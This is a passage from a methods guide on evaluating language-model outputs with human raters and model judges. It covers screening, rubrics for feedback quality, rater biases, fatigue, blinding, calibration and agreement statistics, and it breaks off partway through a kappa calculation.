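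Adding metrics doesn't help with a fault that none of them measures, so if the researcher can name the fault, it is safer to check for it separately. Serbian uses both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and WMT25 asked for Cyrillic in the human-rated task. Three systems wrote at least 95% of the words in Latin letters. One of them, UvA-MT, had a better AutoRank (5.8) than the online service ONLINE-B (6.1), but raters gave UvA-MT 76.2 and ONLINE-B 90.6. A few lines of code can detect the wrong alphabet. The wrong variety of Arabic is harder for a program to detect, but a speaker of Egyptian Arabic can recognize it within a few sentences.

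### Passing doubtful cases to people

A short human check is therefore worthwhile. At 40 seconds a paragraph, one rater could have read 20 of AyaExpanse-32B's translations in 13 minutes and found out whether it was more like Command A or CommandR7B. Reading 20 from each of the 37 systems would have taken 8.3 hours, less than the full rating of two systems. Twenty paragraphs are plenty to detect a gap as wide as that between 3 and 77. They wouldn't separate two systems at 84 and 86, but that doesn't matter if both pass the screen.

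For single outputs, a model judge can select the doubtful cases itself if it can abstain and leave the decision to a person. A simple way to add abstention to a judge that compares two texts is to run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and accept the verdict only if it stays the same.

Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, measured how often a model judge's verdict depended on the order in which it saw two translations. They took eight random translations of each text from WMT25 and had model judges compare every pair in both orders. For English-to-Chinese translations, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave conflicting verdicts on 13.5% of pairs and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash on 51.4%. Wu and colleagues used both orders to cancel the effect of order and did not pass any pairs to people. If they had passed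 on the pairs with conflicting verdicts, people would have had to judge about 135 of every 1,000 pairs with the newer model and 514 with the older one, so the weaker judge would have saved much less work.

A consistent verdict can still be wrong. Wu and colleagues ranked the eight translations by their wins and checked how often the top one was also the raters' favourite. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded 20.2% of the time in Chinese and 36.0% in Russian, while CometKiwi-XL, the version used in AutoRank, managed 15.7% and 16.0%. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the raters, whose scores for Chinese correlated at only 0.23 on the texts they all rated. These figures are for single texts. A metric can rank whole systems better than this because averaging over hundreds of paragraphs removes much of its random error, though not a systematic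 bias such as a preference for the wrong kind of Arabic.

The researcher therefore needs some human ratings to decide when a judge should abstain. She can have people rate a small set of outputs, measure how often the judge's verdicts match theirs at each level of consistency or stated confidence, and accept verdicts only at the levels where they match often enough. She has to do this separately for each criterion. Abstaining can filter out verdicts that are inconsistent or given with low confidence, but not errors the judge makes consistently and with high confidence. In the counselling study, for example, GPT-5 could have been perfectly consistent on safety and still have missed GPT-4o's lead.

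### Letting human ratings do the screening

The WMT organizers gave up the automatic cut the following year. Their plan for WMT26 (2026) was to have people evaluate every submitted system, except obviously broken ones, and to release no preliminary automatic ranking. They kept the option of dropping the worst unconstrained systems if far too many entered. To make this feasible, they planned "dynamic sampling", in which raters see less and less output from systems that are doing badly. Their report, which Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists in the November 2026 conference programme, is subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". In a contrastive evaluation, raters see several systems' translations of the same text side by side.

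Pearmut, the rating tool that WMT26 used, includes a version of dynamic sampling called ε-greedy. Most of the time, it gives the rater a translation from one of the systems that are currently ahead. With a small probability ε, it picks any system at random. If ε is 0.2, about one rating in five goes to a system chosen at random from all of them, so a good system that scored poorly early on by chance can still recover.

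Dynamic sampling still screens systems, because weak ones get fewer ratings, but human ratings now determine which systems are weak. A system that wrote Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic would fall behind within its first few rated paragraphs, even if it had a high XCOMET score. The drawback is that the lower half of the ranking is less certain. In WMT25, the best and weakest of the rated Egyptian Arabic systems each got 398 ratings. Under dynamic sampling, the weakest might get a few dozen, enough to show that it is poor but not whether it is better than another poor system.

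## Judging comprehension, specificity and feedback quality in the second phase

Outputs that pass the screening need a detailed rating, but "specific" and "valuable" are too broad to score directly. A usable rubric turns each quality into a question about the text, lists what raters must read before answering, and defines each score.

### Four criteria and their neighbours

Geheeb and colleagues defined each of their four second-phase criteria in a single question, which leaves some boundaries open.

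Comprehension is whether the comments get the idea right. To judge it, a rater must read the same text that the model received. Half the texts in the game-idea study were summaries, and a rater who knew the full version could give the model credit for a lucky guess. Comprehension is different from completeness, because a reply can discuss all ten aspects of a game and still get its main rule wrong. A reply can also avoid mistakes by repeating the designer's own phrases. The top score should therefore require a correct point that connects two parts of the idea, such as that a strict time limit discourages exploration.

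Specificity is whether the comments fit this idea and few others, similar to Meena's specificity question for chat replies. The rater must have read the idea and, ideally, several of the model's replies to other ideas, because a remark that seems tailored may appear in all of them. Raters can easily mistake detail for specificity. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a dataset of people's preferences between long answers, defines specificity as precision and depth of explanation. Three detailed paragraphs on colour theory would score well under that definition but badly under the game-idea study's.

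Invented content, which the game-idea study calls hallucination, is anything the comments present as part of the idea that the text neither states nor implies. The rater needs the whole text at hand, since overlooking one sentence can make a true statement look invented. Inventions are most easily confused with comprehension errors. It helps to count a statement that contradicts the text as a comprehension error and a statement about something the text doesn't mention as an invention, so that the rater doesn't deduct points twice for one mistake.

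Feedback quality is whether the advice is sound and worth the designer's time. The rater needs experience of game design and some facts about the project, because "add online multiplayer" may be good advice for a studio but impractical for one person working at weekends. Raters may instead score how much they like the reply, which may depend on its friendly tone or its length. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of feedback in statistics teaching, criticizes earlier research for relying mostly on vague criteria such as "helpfulness". Raters can avoid this by checking whether the comment identifies a real weakness, explains why it matters and suggests what to do about it.

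### When a requested suggestion looks like an invention

The raters in the game-idea study could not decide whether locations the model had added were inventions or suggestions. The sentence's wording can settle most of these cases. If an idea is set on a space station and doesn't mention a greenhouse, "You could add a greenhouse" is a suggestion. "The greenhouse gives players a quiet place to talk" is an invention, because it treats the greenhouse as part of the idea. "The greenhouse could have a locked door" contains both an invention (the greenhouse) and a suggestion (the locked door). "The station's airlocks are important locations" is neither, because a space station implies airlocks and the prompt allowed aspects that a reader could easily infer.

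An invented detail that suits the game's setting may deserve a higher score for feedback quality, but it can still mislead readers. The designer will spot an invented greenhouse at once, while a teammate who reads only the comments may believe it exists. Raters can count these unmarked suggestions separately from worse inventions, since a small change to the prompt, such as requiring the word "Suggestion" before every new element, might remove most of them.

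Claims about the outside world need a separate label. A rater can't check "games like this sell well" against the designer's text.

### Scoring two comments on one idea

Suppose a designer submits this idea:

> The player keeps a lighthouse on a remote island. Many ships pass each night, but the lamp has only enough oil to guide three of them ashore. Some carry supplies and others carry refugees. The ending depends on whom the player saved.

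Comment A reads:

> The concept has a clear core mechanic but doesn't describe an art style. A consistent style and colour palette that suit the mood would improve it. It would also help to make the player's goals clear from the start and to test early whether the difficulty is balanced.

Comment B reads:

> The oil refills whenever a ship lands, so players can save everyone and never face a hard choice. I suggest limiting the refills. Showing who is on board before the player decides would make leaving a ship in the dark feel like abandoning people. The harbour market already gives players a good reason to guide the supply ships.

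A rater could score them with this rubric:

| Criterion | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Correct, and connects parts of the idea | Correct but superficial | Gets a main element wrong |
| Specificity | Most points fit only this idea | Some points fit only this idea | Would fit almost any idea |
| Invented content | Nothing new except marked suggestions | An invention that no advice depends on | Advice depends on an invention |
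| Feedback quality | Sound, reasoned and ready to use | Sound but vague, or a mix of good and bad advice | No useful advice |

The scores are:

| Criterion | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 1 | 0 |
| Specificity | 0 | 2 |
| Invented content | 2 | 1 |
| Feedback quality | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

Comment A is right that the art style is missing, but the same comment could apply to hundreds of other games. Comment B contradicts the rule about oil, which is a comprehension error, and mentions a harbour market that the idea doesn't contain. Its advice to limit the refills solves a problem that doesn't exist, but its advice to show who is on board is good. The equal totals don't show these differences, so a report should give the score for each criterion.

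Real ratings also differ from one criterion to another. In *How Good is ChatGPT in Giving Advice on Your Visualization Design?*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2023) scored answers to 119 questions about charts on six criteria, each from 1 to 5. ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, averaged 4.92 for covering the whole question and 4.93 for clarity, but only 3.44 for depth. People on a web forum averaged 4.37 for coverage, 4.30 for clarity and 3.52 for depth. A first phase that checked coverage and clarity would have favoured ChatGPT, although its answers were rated no deeper than the forum's.

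### A rubric for feedback on students' answers

In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) developed a rubric for feedback in an introductory programming course, where students had to explain in plain English what a piece of code does. The feedback was supposed to help them try again without telling them the answer. The last column gives the range of agreement between pairs of raters, measured by a weighted kappa that counts a two-point disagreement as four times as serious as a one-point disagreement.

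| Criterion | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Recognizes important things the student got right | Vague praise, or stress on minor points | Ignores what is right, or gives unearned praise | 0.52–0.61 |
| Identification | Clearly states at least one critical error or omission | Implies an error, or describes it vaguely | Misses the key error, or calls something correct wrong | 0.44–0.46 |
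| Guidance | Clear, specific advice that is very likely to help | Vague advice, or a mix of good and bad | No usable advice, or advice that makes the answer worse | 0.52–0.60 |
| Concealment | Reveals nothing the student doesn't already understand | Reveals part of the answer | Gives the whole answer, the exact missing piece or a wrong answer | 0.67–0.75 |
| Conversationality | Brief, natural and addressed to the student | Lists, greetings or small language errors | Not addressed to the student, too long or confusing | 0.24–0.46 |

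The researchers took 90 real student answers. Nine teaching assistants each wrote feedback on 30 of them, and OpenAI's o1 model wrote feedback on all 90, for a total of 360 messages. Three of the researchers rated the messages without knowing who or what had written each one. In each of three calibration rounds, they separately scored 20 messages, half of them from the model, then discussed their disagreements and refined the rubric. They rated the rest without discussion and used the median of the three scores.

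Agreement was moderate for most criteria, even after 60 practice messages. On acknowledgment, pairs of raters were two points apart on 14% to 21% of messages and one point apart on only 5% to 11%. One likely reason is that "You're close!" gets a 2 if the student is close and a 0 if not, so raters who judge the student's answer differently give scores two points apart. On conversationality, pairs of raters gave the same score at least 92% of the time, and kappa was low mainly because nearly every message got a 2.

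The model averaged 8.50 out of 10. The nine assistants' averages ranged from 5.97 to 9.63, with an overall mean of 7.91, and two assistants averaged higher than the model. Of the model's messages, 79% scored 8 or more, compared with 62% of the assistants'. On the separate criteria, one assistant lost points for seldom acknowledging what students had got right, and another for tending to write "Incorrect answer" and then give the solution. Longer messages tended to score higher, but with only ten writers this could easily be chance, and the assistant who wrote the most scored below average.

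These scores partly measure how well each writer followed instructions, because the assistants and the model all received guidelines that matched the five criteria. Chen and colleagues attributed much of the variation among the assistants to how well they followed those guidelines. The model also had a small advantage because its guidelines came from a later version of the rubric.

The researchers started with four levels per criterion but could not tell them apart reliably. They found the step from 0 to 1 much larger than the step from 1 to 2, and considered a message unacceptable if it scored 0 on any criterion. One message earned 7 points although it gave the student the exact missing piece of the answer. Both comments on the lighthouse game would fail by the same standard.

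Chen and colleagues would give guidance the most weight and might drop conversationality, which rarely separates current models. They expect acknowledgment, identification and guidance to work in other subjects. Concealment would make no sense for game ideas, which have no correct answer to hide.

### A rubric for feedback during surgery

In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose the criteria. They used 4,210 remarks that surgeons made to trainees during robot-assisted operations. The table shows the described levels, and its last column gives the agreement between two human raters (weighted kappa).

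| Criterion | Score 1 | Score 3 | Score 5 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | Neutral or negative | Mild ("That's fine.") | Enthusiastic ("Excellent work!") | 0.79 |
| Urgency | Calm or delayed | Some urgency ("Watch your positioning.") | Demands immediate action ("Immediately stop!") | 0.72 |
| Actionability | Nothing to act on ("That's not right.") | Imprecise ("Adjust your grip.") | A precise step ("Move your needle holder 2 cm forward.") | 0.76 |
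| Timeliness | Long after the action | Soon after the action | During the action ("You're coag'ing again!") | 0.44 |
| Clarity | Confusing ("You know what to do.") | Slightly ambiguous ("Adjust it a bit.") | Concise and unambiguous | 0.67 |
| Reflection | Only directs or evaluates | A limited prompt ("What went wrong there?") | An open question ("Why did you choose that approach?") | 0.71 |

GPT-4o proposed 27 candidate criteria over five separate sessions, seeing 50 remarks in each. The researchers had GPT-4o score every remark on all 27, then grouped the candidates whose scores rose and fell together. Sixteen were in the group that became actionability, including ones named specificity, relevance and constructiveness. All five sessions had proposed a criterion called clarity, but the scores for four of the five rose and fell with those for actionability.

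Good surgical instructions may have all these qualities at once, or GPT-4o may have based its scores on a general impression, which is called the halo effect when people do it. Researchers can run the same check on their own rubric. If specificity and feedback quality rise and fall together across every output, the two scores contain little more information than one.

The agreement figures come from only 30 remarks, and the 95% confidence interval for encouragement runs from 0.46 to 0.91. The researchers chose remarks that covered the whole scale, which usually gives a higher kappa than a random sample. The low agreement on timeliness is unsurprising, because raters had to judge each remark's timing from a written transcript of that remark alone, and a rubric can't supply the missing evidence.

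### Notes, levels, checklists and comparisons

Open-ended notes, as in the game-idea study, let raters record things nobody expected. But they don't produce counts, and when a fault is missing from the notes, a reader can't tell whether the output didn't have it or the rater wasn't looking for it.

Rubrics that describe each score level let researchers compare scores across models, but the scores leave out anything the rubric doesn't cover. How much the descriptions help also depends on their wording. In the study of chart advice, Kim and colleagues defined the levels of coverage by the percentage of the user's questions answered, which raters can work out by counting. Their levels of depth use words such as "superficial" and "good", so each rater has to decide what those words mean.

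A checklist splits a criterion into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the comment mention an element that appears in the idea?" Raters can answer these quickly, and the answers show what is missing, but they don't record how well a comment meets the criterion. Chen and colleagues describe a 2024 checklist by Scarlatos and others with five questions about feedback on school mathematics. GPT-4's feedback got nearly perfect marks on all five, which left little room to detect a better model, although GPT-4 was also the main judge. Checklists work better for detecting invented content, because raters can check a reply sentence by sentence. In another 2024 study that Chen and colleagues describe, two people did this for feedback on student projects and reached a kappa of 0.69.

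Paired comparisons let raters detect small differences between two outputs without agreeing on what each score on a rating scale means. The result doesn't show whether either output is good, or why raters preferred one. Jahan and colleagues tried to recover the reasons by using software to score about 5,000 pairs of answers on nine criteria, then fitting a statistical model to people's choices. Coherence (weight 0.59) and completeness (0.41) were the strongest predictors of which answer people chose, while factuality (0.05) and specificity (0.04) had little predictive weight. The low weights may partly reflect poor measurement, since the specificity scores came from a model developed for company earnings calls. Still, a researcher who uses only paired comparisons may select again for qualities that the first phase already checked.

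For most two-phase studies, a rating scale that describes each level, combined with a short written note, is a good compromise. When raters give the lowest score, they can quote the passage that led to it, which takes little time and lets someone else check the judgement.

### How criteria change once raters see outputs

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" for a problem people had when grading model outputs. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading helped them work out their criteria. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen, so nobody could have written them all in advance.

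Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, examined how criteria change and which kinds of criteria different evaluators write. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian or tutor. Each person read three requests to a language model and wrote criteria for a good response. After reading three outputs for each request, they revised their criteria or added new ones. Five language models did the same tasks.

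Before seeing any outputs, the experts used their professional knowledge. For example, one dietitian required any recommended cereal to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. Lay people cared more about layout, plain language and practical matters such as cost. The language models mostly restated the request.

After seeing the outputs, people added criteria to address errors and gaps. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an output recommended it. The language models' new criteria mostly described what the outputs already contained, and some contradicted the experts' criteria. One model's criteria required an explanation of the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. A teacher wanted the response to stop after the first hint, while a model's criteria required all the next steps.

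After seeing outputs, everyone also paid more attention to the same visible features. The dietitians had written no criteria about whether the output was understandable before this, and wrote an average of 4.2 afterwards. Their new criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. Szymanski and colleagues therefore questioned how much of this drift was real learning and how much was overfitting to the examples. They recommended that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs and, if the budget allows, return later to look for errors and omissions. They have not yet tested whether this leads to better ratings.

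The problem is worse in a two-phase study, because the screening exposes raters to many outputs before the detailed rating begins. If they revise the rubric using only the chosen model's outputs, they may treat that model's typical outputs as the standard. It is safer to write the rubric from the task alone, try it on a few outputs from every model, revise it, and finalize it before rating new outputs. If a rater discovers a serious fault that the rubric doesn't cover, the researcher can add a criterion, but must also apply it to the outputs already scored.

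### Whether people use the feedback that raters prefer

Raters who give feedback a high quality score are predicting that it will help someone. Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025) ran the best direct test of such predictions so far in *AI, Expert or Peer?*. They gave 273 student teachers a flawed learning goal for a mathematics lesson and one of 30 feedback messages, chosen at random. Experts, fellow students and a language model had each written ten of the messages. The participants guessed who had written their message, rated it and revised the goal.

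Message quality, as coded by the researchers, was the only variable significantly associated with uptake, the extent to which participants applied the suggestions. Participants rated the model's messages more highly when they believed a person had written them, but this belief didn't affect uptake. A message's positive or negative tone was associated with its rating but not its uptake, while its instructional features were associated with both. These results support judging feedback with a rubric instead of asking recipients whether they liked it. But the experiment didn't vary quality independently of the 30 messages' other features, and the task was a single sentence with three known mistakes.

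In the surgical study, the rate at which trainees changed what they were doing was 22% higher for each extra point of actionability and 24% higher for each point of timeliness. Clarity made no significant difference. The rate was 12% lower for each point of encouragement and 28% lower for each point of reflection, which makes sense, since praise seldom calls for a change and a question calls for thought. These are associations, and surgeons probably give precise, immediate orders when something obviously needs to change. They still show that different aspects of feedback quality relate differently to whether trainees act on it. A rubric for game ideas should give weight to reflection if the designer is supposed to rethink the concept, and to actionability if she is supposed to fix it.

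Whether people benefit from feedback is harder to establish. *FeedEval* (2026), which introduces a model-based judge of essay feedback, found that feedback its judge rated highly led to larger improvements in revised essays, while feedback that GPT-5.1 rated highly did not consistently do so. But small language models revised the essays and another model scored them, so the result may not apply to students. In *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?* (2026), 10,195 school students revised their writing after receiving comments from a language model and a teacher, and the average model-assigned grade rose from 80.7 to 85.8. That comparison can't separate the effect of the comments from the effect of writing a second draft.

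Recipients' ratings of feedback can greatly overstate its benefit. Chen and colleagues describe a 2024 trial by Meyer and others with 459 secondary students. Students who got feedback from GPT-3.5 rated it 1.19 standard deviations more useful than a control group rated a plain instruction to revise. But their revised essays were only 0.19 standard deviations better, and their next essays weren't significantly better. In a 2025 trial by Pankiewicz and Baker, 81% of programming students found a model's feedback very or extremely useful, but their later test scores were no higher than the control group's, although they finished faster.

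People also have to want feedback to benefit from it. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) reports small learning gains that depended on how readily learners sought support, even though most learners who rated the feedback found it helpful. The student pilot in the game-idea study found a similar gap between liking the tool and planning to use its suggestions.

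In the second phase, the researcher can also run a small test by giving some of the rated comments to the people whose work they concern and recording which suggestions they adopt. Since people sometimes adopt bad advice, other raters should then compare the work before and after revision, without knowing which version is which. Some participants should revise without comments, so the researcher can measure how much revision alone improves the work.

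## How raters err and how far they agree

Even with a clear rubric, raters make mistakes. Some are random, like a careless click, and largely cancel out over many judgements. Others skew most raters' judgements in the same direction, so adding raters doesn't remove them and agreement figures don't reveal them.

### Confident and well-formatted text

Raters who rely on tone, which is easier to judge than factual accuracy, will miss errors in confident text. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by secretly instructing models to respond either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd workers marked whether each response contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table shows the share of responses in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

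| Style | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported fewer errors as the style became more confident, while the researchers found more. The researchers read only about 50 to 60 responses in each style, so their figures of 20.3% and 24.6% differ by about two responses, which could be chance. The gap between the crowd workers and the researchers is much too large to be chance. However, the researchers knew what they were testing and could probably recognize the styles, so they may have checked confident responses more strictly.

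The evidence on formatting is newer and more mixed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of responses that people had already compared. People chose the response with a list or similar structure 65.5% of the time when only one had it, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. These figures don't prove bias, because the responses with lists may have been better in other ways.

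The researchers therefore also used GPT-4o to create pairs that differed mainly in one feature, and had three people compare each pair. The link between lists and people's choices was stronger in these pairs than in the original data, while the link with jargon was weaker. Averaged across all five features (lists, jargon, length, flattery and vagueness), people slightly preferred the version without the added feature. Lists seem to sway raters, though they can also make an answer easier to use.

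The effect of length on raters' choices varies widely. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), people comparing Hindi responses for relevance preferred the longer one 85.6% of the time. Some of that preference may be justified, since a longer response can contain more relevant information. *compar:IA* (2026), a report on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, names other possible influences, including emojis, the opening words of a response and how fast it appears.

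Researchers can remove some of these influences by showing every output in full and in the same layout. In a two-phase study, they can strip out headings and bold type before the detailed rating, since raters have already given credit for format in the first phase. To judge factual accuracy, raters can list the claims in each output and check them one by one, which reduces the influence of their overall impression.

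### One impression colouring every criterion

A rater who dislikes an output may mark it down on every criterion (the halo effect). Hosking and colleagues tested for this by showing raters some responses that the same model had written for a different request. These responses should fail on relevance, but they are no more likely than others to contain factual errors or contradict themselves.

The raters reported more factual errors and contradictions in the misplaced responses, even though their instructions explained that correct but irrelevant information should still pass on both criteria. They didn't report more repetition, refusals or formatting faults. First impressions seem to affect ratings most when a criterion takes effort to check.

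Researchers often cite correlated scores as evidence of the same problem. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), which draws lessons from the history of machine translation, takes them as a sign that people struggle to separate criteria such as adequacy and fluency. Correlated scores are weaker evidence because, as with the surgical feedback, good qualities may simply occur together.

Researchers studying game ideas could use the misplaced-response test by pairing an idea with a well-written comment on a different game. The comment should get the lowest scores for comprehension and specificity, but its usual score for clarity. If its clarity score also falls, the raters are letting one impression affect the others.

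Overlapping criteria make the problem worse. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, gave raters separate definitions of readability, fluency, comprehensibility and understandability, and the raters found them circular and hard to tell apart. Using fewer criteria helps, as does having raters score every output on one criterion before starting the next. With four criteria and 30 outputs, this could mean 120 readings per rater instead of 30, but giving different criteria to different raters would reduce how much each has to read.

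### Reading only part of the text

Some raters decide before they finish reading. To measure this in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Each of the 300 participants compared ten pairs of responses, and three people judged each pair.

Raters skipped an average of 21.71 words in the response they rejected and 15.63 in the one they chose. The rejected responses were slightly shorter on average (130 words against 142), so length doesn't explain the difference. Most of the skipping happened near the end of a response, which suggests that raters often made up their minds partway through.

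Raters who skip part of a response are sometimes right to do so. If the response is nonsense from the start, reading the rest won't change the verdict. Skipping is riskier when the useful part comes last. In the game-idea study, the prompt told the model to put its suggestions at the end, which is where these raters skipped the most.

Agreement figures are unlikely to show whether raters read the whole text, because two raters who both skip the last paragraph can still agree perfectly. Pairs of raters who agreed had read 58% of the words on average, compared with 57% for pairs who disagreed. Even careful readers score well below 100% on this measure, because they barely pause on words like "the".

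Raters in a second phase may skip more or less than this, because the blurred text slowed people down and because choosing between two responses is different from rating one in depth. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each response. For game comments, it would be simpler to have raters quote the most useful suggestion, which requires them to look for it.

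### Fatigue and careless work

Two-phase studies can tire raters because the hardest work comes last. In the essay example, each rater spends 3 hours on checks and then 7.5 hours on detailed ratings.

The evidence on fatigue is limited. Popp and colleagues interviewed five people who had compared every pair of eight short texts, which took an average of 61 minutes. Three called the task tedious or exhausting, and some had skimmed. The interviews show that raters can tire, but they don't measure how much fatigue changes the scores.

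Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *GENIE: Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation*, found that some crowd workers answered correctly at first and later chose answers arbitrarily. These workers were few, but they sometimes did up to half of the work. The researchers caught them with test questions that paired an input either with a human-written answer, which should score well, or with the answer to a different input, which should score badly. In an evaluation of German-to-English translation, they removed 5 of 88 workers this way.

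A few test questions per rater aren't enough to detect carelessness reliably. In simulations of one detection method, its more cautious versions caught at most a third of the careless workers who had answered four or fewer test questions, but at least 77% of those who had answered 5 to 14. If one item in ten is a test question, a rater who judges thirty outputs answers only three, so a small study needs a higher proportion of test questions.

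Test questions won't catch a conscientious rater who is tired. Short sessions reduce fatigue, and showing the outputs in a different random order to each rater keeps it from always affecting the same model. Repeating a few early outputs at the end shows whether a rater's standards have changed.

### Experts and crowd workers

Part of the gap between crowd workers and researchers in the study by Hosking and colleagues probably arose because the workers spent little time on each pair of responses. They earned £0.60 per pair and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes checking a pair for seven kinds of error, even though the instructions included looking up facts on Wikipedia or Google.

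The researchers generally used the most common answer among four workers, which may have widened the gap because an error that only one worker noticed didn't count. Majority voting suits matters of opinion, but for faults that are easy to miss, having a second person check every reported fault works better.

Expertise helps most when a rating depends on factual knowledge. An experienced designer can recognize that a proposed feature would take a small team a year to build, and a crowd worker probably can't. Experts can still disagree widely about qualities such as cultural appropriateness, as the counselling study below shows.

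### Different uses of the same scale

Even raters who notice the same things can give different scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, describe a 100-point scale on which one rater uses only 0 to 10 and another only 90 to 100. If the first rates one model and the second another, the scores will mostly measure the difference between the raters. Having every rater judge every model fixes this, as long as the raters use equally wide ranges.

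Averaging rounded scores can also reverse a single rater's preference. Suppose a rater judges quality in fine steps from 0 to 5 but has to round up to a whole number. The rater judges two comments from model X to be 2.9 each, and two from model Y to be 2.1 and 3.1. X is better on average, 2.9 against 2.6. But after rounding, X's comments both score 3 and Y's score 3 and 4, so Y wins by 3.5 to 3. Rounding can change the result only when the models are less than a point apart, but gaps that small are common among models that have passed a screening.

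Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also had people rate stories from GPT-3 models of different sizes. They expected five differences, such as a preference for larger models over smaller ones. Only two appeared in the average ratings on a five-point scale. All five appeared when the raters instead read some output from two systems and estimated how likely they were to prefer one over the other. The test assumes the five expectations were correct.

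### Carrying a verdict into the second phase

A rater who has just failed an output for clarity may start the detailed rating with a low opinion of it. This can easily happen under model-level screening, because the chosen model's failed outputs go on to the detailed rating with the rest. In the game-idea study, between four and seven of DeepSeek's thirty replies had failed on completeness or clarity, and the same two researchers then rated those replies for comprehension and specificity. The researchers had also just read sixty replies from Llama and Qwen, many of them loops, which may have made DeepSeek's ordinary replies look better than they were.

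The evidence for this risk is indirect. The closest comes from Hosking and colleagues, who collected overall quality scores from two groups of raters. One group gave only a score, while the other first checked each response for a list of errors. The second group's scores were more closely related to the errors, which the researchers called a priming effect. But the second group had also marked those errors, so some of the closer relationship could come from raters being consistent with themselves.

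Average scores avoid that problem. Falcon 40B led MPT 30B by 0.03 points on a five-point scale among people who gave only a score, but MPT led by 0.11 among those who had checked for errors. Falcon had more errors of relevance and format, so the checklist may have made people weigh these more heavily. Differences this small could also be due to chance. Even if they are real, they show that a checklist can change what raters pay attention to, not that a verdict on a particular output affects its later scores.

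Using fresh raters for the second phase removes the risk. Hosking and colleagues took a similar precaution by barring participants from doing more than one type of rating task. *How Do We Answer Complex Questions* also used different people for its two phases, though for other reasons.

If only two raters are available, each can screen half of the outputs and rate the other half in detail, so that neither rates an output they have already judged. Each output then gets only one screening judgement, so measuring agreement requires both raters to screen a small shared sample. If raters do score outputs they screened themselves, the researcher can test whether the first verdict affects the later rating by having an outsider rate some of the same outputs without seeing the screening results. If the original raters are harsher than the outsider only on outputs they had failed, their earlier verdicts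 are probably influencing their ratings.

### Raters who know what to expect

Researchers often rate the outputs themselves. In the game-idea study, for example, both raters had helped define the ten aspects. Such raters know what they meant by each criterion, so they may agree closely even if the written rubric is vague. Giving a few outputs to someone who has only the rubric will show whether it is clear enough for others to use.

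Knowing which model wrote an output may also bias a rater's judgment towards what they expect from that model. The best evidence for this is the experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues, where people rated a language model's messages higher if they thought a person had written them. The bias may be weaker when raters compare two models, but hiding the models' names takes almost no effort. Han and colleagues hid them from their psychiatrists. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of models' recurring phrases, recommends hiding them where feasible.

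Hiding which model wrote each output isn't always feasible, because raters soon learn to recognize a model by its repetitive loops or stray Chinese characters. To check whether the hiding worked, the researcher can ask raters at the end to guess which model wrote each output. With three models equally represented, random guesses would be right a third of the time, so a much higher rate means that raters could tell the models apart.

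Random order is a sensible precaution too, although people seem less affected by position than model judges. De Langis and colleagues found no tendency among people to choose the first or second response. The model judges in *PRIMEAPE* favoured the first response on every criterion and in every language. With human raters, random order mainly helps by spreading out fatigue and the effect of whatever they read just before.

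### Calibration

Calibration, like the practice rounds in the study of programming feedback, takes time. Mei and colleagues needed three weeks to calibrate the coders for their survey of research papers. Everyone coded the same ten papers, discussed their disagreements with the lead researchers, and then coded five more.

Even then, the three coders matched the lead researchers' answers only 69% of the time when they had to choose one option from several, and 53% of the time when more than one could apply. These questions concerned what a paper reported, which should be easier to settle than whether a comment is valuable. Because errors remained, one of the lead authors rechecked 105 papers that others had coded.

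Calibration should use outputs that aren't part of the study, since raters who have discussed an output can no longer judge it independently. Calibration can teach raters to share a mistake. If the lead researcher wrongly assumes that long comments are specific, a few rounds of discussion may persuade the other raters to assume the same. Including a few outputs with known faults, such as an invented location that the researcher has inserted, helps to check whether the raters are becoming more accurate as well as agreeing more often.

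### What an agreement figure hides

The same judgements can produce very different agreement figures. Suppose two raters screen 30 outputs for clarity, and each fails one, but not the same one. They agree on 28 of 30, or 93%.

Both raters passed 29 of 30, so by chance they would agree on

(29/30)² + (1/30)² = 0.936

of the outputs. They actually agreed on slightly less, so

κ = (0.933 − 0.936) / (1 − 0.936) = −0.03.

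According to kappa, they might as well have answered at random.

Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, uses a different estimate of chance. For yes-or-no questions it is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average pass rate. Here that gives 2 × 29/30 × 1/30 = 0.064, so

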